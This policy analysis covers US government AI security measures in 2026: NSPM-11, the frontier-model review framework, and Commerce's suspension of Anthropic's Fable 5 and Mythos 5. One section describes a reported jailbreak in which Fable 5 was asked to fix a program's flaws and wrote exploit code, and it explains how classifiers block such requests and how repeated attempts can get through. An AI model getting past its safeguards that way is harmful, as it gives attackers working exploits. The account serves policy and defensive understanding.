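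The Congressional Research Service also said the order could fail if major developers do not take part, if the criteria cover too few models, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The first problem is probably the most serious, because the companies most willing to submit a model are likely to be those that already test carefully. The order also does nothing to slow Chinese developers, whose models anyone can download.

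The British results on Mythos suggest that the time limit matters too. Mythos kept improving on the simulated attacks as the institute gave it more computation, up to the limit of the tests, and a newer version solved a simulation that the first had failed to solve. The order does not say whether a developer should submit an updated model for another review.

The Congressional Research Service warned that holding information about unreleased models and unrepaired flaws would make the government's own systems an attractive target for spies. Because of the secrecy, outsiders also cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" without evidence they can verify. It was also unclear whether a company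 could give a model to friendly governments for their own tests during the American review. An industry source raised this question in May, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, still listed it as unanswered in October.

Several law firms expected the scheme to grow. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described it as voluntary in form but backed by significant institutions, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) said it could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Sacks had feared this outcome, while supporters of compulsory testing hoped for it. Both had good reason to expect it, because once the NSA has a benchmark and a staff of testers, Congress could make access compulsory with a fairly short statute.

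## June 2026: what the memorandum now in force requires of defence and intelligence agencies

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, three days after his order on frontier models. The memorandum rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which ended the Framework's prohibited uses and minimum practices. It is about six pages long and leaves most of the detailed rules to documents that officials had three or four months to write.

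NSPM-11 covers the "national security enterprise", meaning the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, and other agencies that use national security systems or have another national security role. Unlike the Framework, it therefore covers some ordinary office software that is also subject to M-25-21, such as a chatbot in a Pentagon personnel department.

### The four pillars

The White House arranged the policy under four headings, which it calls pillars.

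To adopt more AI sooner, agencies must look for missions where it would help, remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying it, and give their staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay". The memorandum gives no test for which barriers are unnecessary.

Adaptation is about where agencies get their AI. They should start with commercial or open-source products from a range of large and small suppliers. If security or the mission rules out a commercial product, they can customise one or build their own, and they should share the result with other agencies where possible. The Pentagon had already announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's fact sheet.

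The memorandum's assurance provisions require agencies to make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, that it operates within the law, and that no outsider can switch it off. Agencies must also test it and protect it from attack.

NSPM-11's accountability provisions set a few limits on what agencies may do with AI and make commanders, directors and agency heads responsible for its use at every level of command. NSPM-11 mentions none of the chief AI officers, governance boards or civil liberties officers that NSM-25 relied on.

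Adoption and assurance can conflict, and NSPM-11 has no rule for which takes priority. If developers release a better model every two months and a full test takes three, analysts will always be using either an old model or an untested one.

### Reliable, robust, steerable and controllable

NSPM-11 defines all four words. Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model to find missile launchers in satellite images, and the contract requires the model to find 95% of the launchers in clear daylight images.

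- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. The model is reliable if it keeps finding 95% of the launchers in clear images.
- Robustness is the ability to keep up performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. A model that still finds 85% of launchers under snow or camouflage is more robust than one that finds 40%.
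- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues a given set of objectives. The agency might want to retrain the model to accept more false alarms in return for missing fewer launchers.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and its results and to correct it. Analysts would need to notice if the model began to miss a new type of launcher, and be able to withdraw it.

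None of the definitions contains a number. Engineers normally express reliability as a probability over a stated period, because almost nothing works "without failure" forever. The measurable standards therefore have to come from contracts and from the test methods that officials were due to submit in October.

The definition of steerability also leaves open whose objectives count. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, takes steerability to mean "steerable to the commander's intent" in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations. That is probably what the White House wanted, but the wording would fit equally well if a supplier trained its own refusals into a model.

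The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as how an agency prepares for, investigates and recovers from malfunctions, attacks and data leaks, but does not use the term anywhere else. Perhaps officials meant to use it in the classified annex or in later guidance. The public text does not require anyone to report an AI failure.

### Who can switch a system off

Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that American personnel depend on, without the government's knowledge and approval. Grammatically, the condition about approval may apply only to modifications, but the White House's fact sheet also applies it to disabling and degrading a system. That reading makes more sense, because the government might ask a supplier to shut down a faulty model.

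The clause concerns what a supplier is able to do, whatever it intends. If the launcher-finding model runs in the company's own data centre, the company can cut off access, slow the service or replace the model overnight. A contract can forbid these actions, but the company would still be able to take them unless the agency ran its own copy on computers the company does not control. That costs more, and the agency would have to install every improvement itself. Agencies will probably use contract terms for office tools and insist on their own copies for systems that matter in combat, which the words "or other means" allow.

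Contracts offer no protection against an adversary. An agency can make it harder for foreign hackers to break a system, but not impossible.

The clause would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. If Judge Lin's findings about deployed Claude models are right, the Pentagon's arrangement already met the requirement. Officials could still argue that refusals trained into a model "prevent use" of it, much as the D.C. Circuit's majority later reasoned about a different law.

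### When a contract has to end

As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. This includes work such companies do as subcontractors. The duty applies to specified Pentagon and intelligence systems and to national security systems elsewhere, so it would not by itself require, for example, the Department of Education to end its contract with such a company.

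The standard is hard to apply to suppliers because the pillars are instructions to agencies. For example, officials have to "accelerate AI adoption" across the government. A supplier can only make that harder for them, and they decide which conduct counts. In *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Freedberg (2026) read the clause as covering any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. That is a reasonable guess about the clause's purpose, but the memorandum contains no such rule, nor does it include the phrase "any lawful use" from Hegseth's January order to the Pentagon.

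In another respect, the clause is broader than Freedberg's reading. The pillars also forbid "ideological bias", so officials could count a model's answers on political questions against its developer. The words "repeatedly" and "pattern" suggest that one refusal is not enough, but NSPM-11 does not specify how many would be, and it gives the company no hearing.

Horowitz and Jack Shanahan, both former Pentagon officials, told Freedberg that the contract provisions came out of the Anthropic dispute. Shanahan is a retired general who founded Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage with AI. He thought the memorandum came too late to affect the lawsuits then in progress but could give the administration a "do-over" if it lost them.

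It lost one and won the other, and the clause could still be useful to it because an agency that ends a contract for convenience doesn't have to prove fault, let alone a risk of sabotage. But the company would lose only its government work. The clause doesn't let Hegseth stop military contractors from buying the company's products for their own offices, as he tried to do with Anthropic.

Agency heads can grant exceptions if they set up a process for doing so. An exception can last up to a year and must be necessary to "responsibly steward" national security. The examples in NSPM-11 are operational needs, testing, sharing intelligence about threats, and other critical missions. The agency must reduce the risks and supervise the work more closely. Its head must personally report the exception in writing to the national security adviser and the President's science adviser within 30 days. NSPM-11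 does not address renewal and requires no report to Congress. Freedberg connected the exceptions to the NSA's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos, which the agency would otherwise have had trouble justifying.

### Censorship, bias and surveillance

The national security enterprise may not develop or use American AI to "censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". All its uses of AI must also be consistent with the Constitution, civil liberties and privacy law.

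The ban on surveillance adds little to existing law, since it covers only what is already unlawful or what nobody has authorised. The Pentagon unit in the earlier example wants to search a year of location records from 10 million American phones. If its lawyers conclude that the search is legal and a superior approves it, the search does not breach NSPM-11. Nguyen credits the memorandum with drawing an immediate line against unlawful domestic surveillance but adds that it does not settle whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides where that line falls. For most classified programmes the executive's own lawyers will decide, because few cases reach a judge.

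The memorandum does not define "ideological bias". The White House's fact sheet mentions a July 2025 executive order against federal use of models with ideological biases or social agendas, so officials will probably look there for a definition. The ban could protect an analyst from a model that slants its summaries. It could also discourage engineers from correcting a facial recognition system that makes more mistakes with one ethnic group, if they fear someone will call the correction ideological. NSM-25 had required agencies to check for such differences.

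EPIC objected that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional rights and privacy protections also cover many non-citizens. EPIC is right about the law, and a President cannot narrow the Constitution by memorandum. NSPM-11 also mentions constitutional protections without limiting them to citizens. In practice, though, an agency might design its training and checks around citizens and give less thought to permanent residents.

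### What was due in September and October

Trump set eleven dated tasks, four of them for 3 September (90 days after signing) and seven for 3 October (120 days).

| Due | Task | In the lead | Publication, under NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update Directive 3000.09 | Secretary of War | No instruction |
| 3 September | Policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and OMB | No instruction |
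| 3 September | Classified annex | Not named | Secret |
| 3 September | Roadmap for access to advanced computing | Science adviser and OMB | No instruction |
| 3 October | Faster procurement of models from several suppliers | Pentagon, Director of National Intelligence (DNI) and agencies with intelligence units | No instruction |
| 3 October | Partnerships to protect companies' AI | Pentagon, Energy Department, DNI and NSA | No instruction |
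| 3 October | Exchanges of data and models between agencies | Pentagon, Energy Department, DNI and NSA | No instruction |
| 3 October | First steps towards a reserve of outside AI experts | Office of Personnel Management | No instruction |
| 3 October | AI training curriculum for staff | DNI and Pentagon | No instruction |
| 3 October | Risk strategy with baseline security practices | DNI, Pentagon and NSA | After White House review |
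| 3 October | Standard methods for testing AI | Pentagon, through the NSA, and DNI | After White House review, where appropriate |

Officials may not have finished the work by these dates, and an outsider would often be unable to tell. Officials only had to submit the test methods for review by 3 October, so a method still unpublished in December may have been submitted on time.

The governance policy is the most important document on the list for people whom the government watches, screens or targets, because it is supposed to serve the same purpose as Biden's Framework. It must include reporting requirements and should be as consistent as possible with M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". If its drafters followed M-25-21 closely, agencies would again have minimum practices for high-impact AI, and people outside the government might also gain a right to appeal. But the qualification lets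 the drafters leave out anything they consider unsuited to secret work. Appeals are a likely omission, since someone on a secret watchlist cannot appeal without learning that they are on it.

The roadmap should include new high-security computing centres and a test range for national security uses of AI, if Congress provides the money. An agency could use the range to test how robust its launcher-finding model is against real decoys and camouflage. The partnerships with companies are partly a defence against distillation attacks, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. They may also include joint red-teaming and help with vetting employees, but only for companies that want to take part.

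A detailed Pentagon rule took effect five days after the first deadline. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes a 37-page instruction that the department's chief information officer signed on 31 August. The article does not connect it to NSPM-11, and the department may well have been writing it before June, but the instruction gives a good idea of what "assurance" could mean in practice. Programmers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to safety or security. Teams must record the models, versions and main datasets they used, so that investigators can trace a fault later. For each capability that uses AI, the responsible part of the department must also set risk requirements, confirm before deployment that the capability performs well enough, and keep monitoring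 it.

The instruction shows that the Pentagon can require human approval and testing while still aiming for speed. It protects the department from bad code, but it would not stop an agency from using well-written software on the wrong people.

### The rewrite of Directive 3000.09

Trump told Hegseth to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and have it reviewed every year. More than ten years passed between the first version and the second, so an annual review is a large change. The new text must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and must fit the four pillars. NSPM-11 contains no instruction to loosen or tighten the senior review, the testing rules or the requirement for human judgment.

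The rewrite was still pending on 24 July, when Tan published his proposals for it. No revised directive was publicly known by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a text with restricted circulation. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is marked as cleared for public release, but NSPM-11 does not require the same of its successor.

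The law firm Crowell & Moring warned clients that the update could "radically" change the American approach to AI in warfare. Horowitz wrote that an update was already expected and made sense given how quickly the technology was changing. He thought it could also make the directive easier for the public to understand, but that everything would depend on its content. There was some reason to expect looser rules, because Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use" implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

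Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) argued for caution in a letter to Hegseth on 12 June. He was worried that autonomous weapons could accidentally kill American troops, allied troops or civilians. He also argued that after such an accident a host government might withdraw the bases and overflight rights that American forces depend on. An adversary that could fool a hastily tested weapon would therefore have a reason to provoke an accident, and in Gallego's scenario a few misleading signals could lead to the loss of an American air base.

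This argument should matter even to officials who care mainly about military strength because, if it is right, keeping that strength depends on testing. Gallego worried that 90 days left too little time to study how any changes might increase the risk. He asked six questions, with answers due by 26 June, including whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff assigned to preventing civilian harm. Two of the questions also covered software that recommends targets to people, which the directive arguably leaves out.

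The Pentagon has been preparing to use far more autonomous weapons. In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November under which the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Officials were to propose its powers over acquisition to Congress by the end of December. According to the memo, the Secretary could delegate his existing authority if legislation did not follow. A command charged with building drones quickly and cheaply will have strong reasons to want a short review, so the directive's wording will matter more than it did when few weapons came close to needing review.

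A diplomatic statement in November may also affect the rewrite. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). How much the agreement would change depends on what "involve" means. If a commander who sends a loitering munition into an area counts as involved, the 2023 directive already complies. If a person must approve each attack, the Pentagon would have to ban weapons that it currently allows.

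### Comparison with NSM-25

| | NSM-25 and its Framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine, with no waivers | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Risk tiers | Prohibited, high-impact, and affecting federal staff | None in the memorandum; the governance policy should follow M-25-21 where appropriate |
| Minimum practices | Impact assessment, realistic tests, bias checks, training, monitoring and others | A general duty to test and secure AI; methods and baseline practices to follow |
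| Waivers | Let an agency skip a safety practice for up to a year, renewable | Let an agency keep a supplier for up to a year |
| Who learned of a waiver | National security adviser within three days; yearly totals for the public | National security adviser and science adviser within 30 days |
| Inventories | Yearly list of high-impact uses | None in the memorandum; the governance policy must include reporting |
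| Testing of frontier models | Tasks and deadlines for the AI Safety Institute, NSA and Energy Department | No tests for misuse; standard methods for testing the government's own AI |

Waivers under the two memoranda have the same time limit but different purposes. Under Biden's NSM-25, an official had to justify using a risky system without a safeguard. Under Trump's NSPM-11, an official has to justify continuing to work with a company that the government has judged uncooperative, because Trump's officials treat suppliers as a source of danger as well as systems.

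Existing law still covers some of the nine lost prohibitions, including those on unlawful discrimination and the unlawful suppression of speech. The public text does not replace the bans that went beyond existing law, such as those on inferring someone's religion from their face and on letting software make the final decision in an asylum case. NSPM-11 also does not mention nuclear weapons. Biden's ban on removing the human from actions critical to a President's nuclear decisions therefore ended with NSM-25, though the policy on nuclear safeguards that Congress enacted in December 2024 remains in effect.

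Nguyen writes that Biden routed voluntary testing of frontier models through NIST, a civilian body, while Trump brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract. This is accurate for AI that agencies buy, but it omits the tests for misuse that NSM-25 had assigned. NSPM-11 assigns none of those tests, and its addressees do not include the Secretary of Commerce, whose department contains CAISI. Trump's order of 2 June covers only hacking. NSM-25's instructions for nuclear, chemical and biological tests lapsed without a public presidential replacement, though the agencies may have continued testing.

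### Speed, safeguards and trust

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". Nguyen disagrees. In his view, the government is using its contracts to gain some control over the companies that built technology it depends on and cannot easily replace, which he sees as neither deregulation nor acceleration.

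The eleven dated tasks give each of them some support. Five mainly help agencies get more AI or more people who can use it: procurement, computing, shared models, the reserve of experts and the curriculum. Four mainly concern control or security: the governance policy, the partnerships, the baseline practices and the test methods. The annex and the rewrite of the directive could serve either purpose. Of the four control or security tasks, only the governance policy is likely to deal in any detail with protecting people from the government's use of AI. The other three deal chiefly with protecting AI from attackers or checking that it works.

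Nguyen also describes a system of "independent evaluation", in which agencies test AI before deployment and monitor it while it runs. Much of this is his view of how the policy should work. NSPM-11 calls for rigorous testing, but it does not specify when testing must happen or use the word "independent".

Horowitz finds "more continuity than change", pointing to the human chain of command, which experts from both parties have long considered the right basis for governing military AI. This is true of the principles, since Biden's officials also wanted humans to be accountable, systems to be tested and agencies to adopt AI faster, but less true of the rules. Under the Framework, a commander could look up whether a use was banned and which checks it needed. Commanders are just as responsible under NSPM-11, but they have much less guidance until the new policies arrive.

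Critics noticed the missing framework most. EPIC complained that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and gives agencies little idea of how to protect them. That was fair when EPIC wrote it, although its statement leaves out that Trump had ordered a governance policy within 90 days. Trump rescinded the Framework at once instead of keeping it in force until the new policy was ready, so for up to three months agencies had no common set of rules apart from general law, older Pentagon and intelligence directives, and whatever internal guidance survived.

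Supporters stressed modernisation. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that had welcomed CAISI's survival, said the memorandum took "meaningful steps" and highlighted its updates to military AI policy and its plans for technical talent. The memorandum's text supports this, though some of its wording is soft. For example, officials only had to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve of experts, and a single meeting might satisfy that requirement.

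NSPM-11 directs agencies to bring in models from several companies, which addresses the dependence on single suppliers that the White House blamed on NSM-25. The contract clause works against that aim, because only a few American companies make the most capable models and each one the government excludes leaves it more dependent on the rest. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies.

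His deeper worry is that a system relying on human accountability works only if the people at the top respect the institutions that check them. He writes that this White House has spent eighteen months showing that it believes executive power has no constraints. NSPM-11 makes his worry harder to dismiss because almost every report under it stays inside the executive branch. If a commander misuses an AI system, the people entitled to know are the commander's superiors, who may have ordered the use.

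## June to December 2026: government decisions on the release of frontier models

Executive Order 14409 gave officials until 1 August 2026 to design a voluntary review of new frontier models. Before they finished, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and the White House persuaded OpenAI to hold one back.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after President Trump signed the order. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had Anthropic's strongest safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive security work.

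On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding.

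### The reported jailbreak

Officials gave their reasons to journalists instead. One told Axios that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, and that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The other company was Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had got past the safeguards on Fable 5, rather than Mythos. The difference matters little, because Fable 5 without its safeguards is roughly Mythos 5.

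The two sides disagreed about what the researchers had obtained. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence from the government. By its account, the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

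Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers no advantage, because they could get the same help from other models without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but officials could easily have repeated the tests.

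Officials still had some reason to worry, because they wrote three days after the release, when nobody could be sure that a narrow technique would not be broadened. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the British AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one.

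Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past them reaches only harmless material. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and says that Amazon's technique did not get beyond it.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. The classifier would be weak protection by itself. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The company therefore also has to detect repeated attempts, which is one reason it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days.

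According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that Lutnick had treated as inadequate.

Part of the difficulty was that nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have started to draft a common scale with four criteria:

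- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn the result into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find the technique.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the last two, because asking a model to fix flaws in a program takes little skill.

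### Export controls on access to a model

The Commerce Department normally controls exports by publishing a rule that lists the goods, software or technology covered. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Lutnick's letter was broader, covering all foreigners rather than particular buyers.

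Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, identifies the two provisions he cited. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, a regulation, allows the department to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

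The government's position is weakest on remote use. Someone in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question receives text, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

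Mayer Brown also points out that the law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another product, and that Lutnick did not identify any product for which the models were necessary. It adds that the regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, which makes it an odd basis for barring Canadians.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, still considered the legal basis plausible on its face. He thought the law applied most clearly to the weights, because they are the actual technology. But a control on the weights would not have affected ordinary users, and it could have locked out some of the foreign researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards. Officials could also argue that dangerous answers, such as working attack code, are the controlled technology. A ban on all foreign access would then make sense only if the safeguards could not separate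 those answers from harmless ones, which was in dispute. The better legal arguments therefore support a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to strike down the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. No court ruled on the order, so no ruling prevents the department from using the same legal theory again.

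### How access returned

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published. They asked who had evaluated the models, whether unrestricted models could do the same things, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what would have to happen before the department restored access. This was far from clear because the official who spoke to Axios had said the model must stay locked down until the government's own security was stronger, a condition Anthropic could not meet by improving its safeguards.

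Lutnick partly lifted the restriction on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, in which he wrote that Anthropic had made significant progress and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He allowed organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction.

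The version with fewer safeguards therefore became available again first. This makes sense if officials cared more about who was using the model than about which requests it would refuse. The approved organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure, while Fable 5 had been on sale to the public.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, almost three weeks after the shutdown. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). That sounds like a broader aim than fixing one jailbreak, but he did not describe it in the second letter, and neither side has fully explained what resolved the dispute.

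When the models returned, Anthropic promised to give government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and to assign staff to help them. It also promised to tell officials about serious jailbreaks, share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and provide computing power for government tests. Some of this was already under way. Anthropic also kept consulting the government about which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could have Mythos 5, though it no longer needed a licence to give them access.

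### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 during the shutdown. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked the company to release it first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 24 June, and reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

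OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The limit applied to all three versions of the model, including Luna, which OpenAI had designed for speed and low cost. OpenAI said that it was limiting access at the government's request and that such a process should not "become the long-term default".

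CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied any approval and said, "No such permission is required or granted." The model was due for general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

The June order's 30-day maximum did not apply to the 13-day delay, because OpenAI's partners already had GPT-5.6. The order sets no limit on how long officials may ask a company to wait between giving partners access to a model and releasing it publicly.

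### The unpublished framework

According to a White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The June order classifies the cyber benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, and many people therefore expected to read it. The official replied that unclassified information was not necessarily something "we are going to broadcast".

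On 4 August the Office of the National Cyber Director went through the text with more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people who spoke anonymously to Axios about the meetings:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase.
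- During a review of up to 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office runs the review.
- Companies should submit models that are close to public release, not early versions.

The reported definition differs slightly from the June order, which covers a model only if its hacking ability passes the threshold. "National security risks" could also include help with a biological weapon. If the sources described the text accurately, officials have more discretion to treat a model as covered than the order suggests.

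Testing a nearly finished model lets officials examine what customers will get. But by then the company has already planned its launch, so acting on a serious finding is more disruptive. A company could avoid some of that disruption by also sharing an early version with CAISI under its separate agreement.

The text may not have been final. Gao wrote that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, and that the White House had put no single official in charge. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick were leading the work together.

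Only companies taking part in the process were to receive the details of the framework. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and no later publication is known.

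There is a reasonable case for hiding the threshold, because a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on storage, confidentiality and the choice of partners, and publishing them wouldn't show anyone how to attack a computer. Secrecy could also undermine the scheme, which depends on companies volunteering. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies outside the briefings might not opt in because they knew too little about the scheme.

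### Open-weight models and allied governments

For now, a developer that publishes its model's weights does not have to consider the framework. According to Axios's sources, the text says that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. But Mitchell reported that officials told companies at the 4 August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

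The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds because testing before release is most valuable for models that developers cannot fix or withdraw afterwards.

Competition is a better argument for the exemption, since a review would delay American open models but not Chinese ones. Open models lag behind closed ones in hacking, which gives defenders some time but does not make open models safe once they catch up. Officials could exempt weaker models by setting a sensible threshold.

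Exempt developers also miss the benefits of taking part. They may not learn what government testers have found in comparable models, and they have no say in which banks or software companies become trusted partners. Nvidia, a strong supporter of open models, had staff in the meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), but a small laboratory without staff there may have to rely on news reports to learn whether officials have changed the exemption.

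It is also unclear whether any allied government can be a trusted partner. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not reply. British government specialists had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch, but under the June letter Anthropic would have needed a licence to let them continue because they are foreign nationals. The American organisations on Lutnick's list regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, while foreign partners had to wait for further talks.

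This could also leave Americans less safe. The British institute published more detailed results on Mythos Preview than anything CAISI has published about an American model this year, and attackers who break into a British bank or software supplier may use it to reach American customers.

### The releases of autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages from 3 September. It was the company's first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own safety rules, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests after realising the model might reach that level.

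OpenAI first released the model to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days. It kept the model's most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) also describes a launch that began with businesses.

This looks like the procedure in the June order, but OpenAI publicly attributed the delay to its own assessment. It is not publicly clear whether the government reviewed Astra under the framework, how long any review lasted, or whether the government chose any of the first users.

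The same is true of Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Both companies have agreements under which CAISI can test models before release, and Anthropic promised expanded access in June, so some government testing is likely. Because the framework is secret, if a model launches on time, outsiders cannot tell whether officials found no problems, found a problem that the company fixed, or never saw the model.

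| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided on the limit | Commerce Department | OpenAI, at the White House's request | OpenAI, by its own account |
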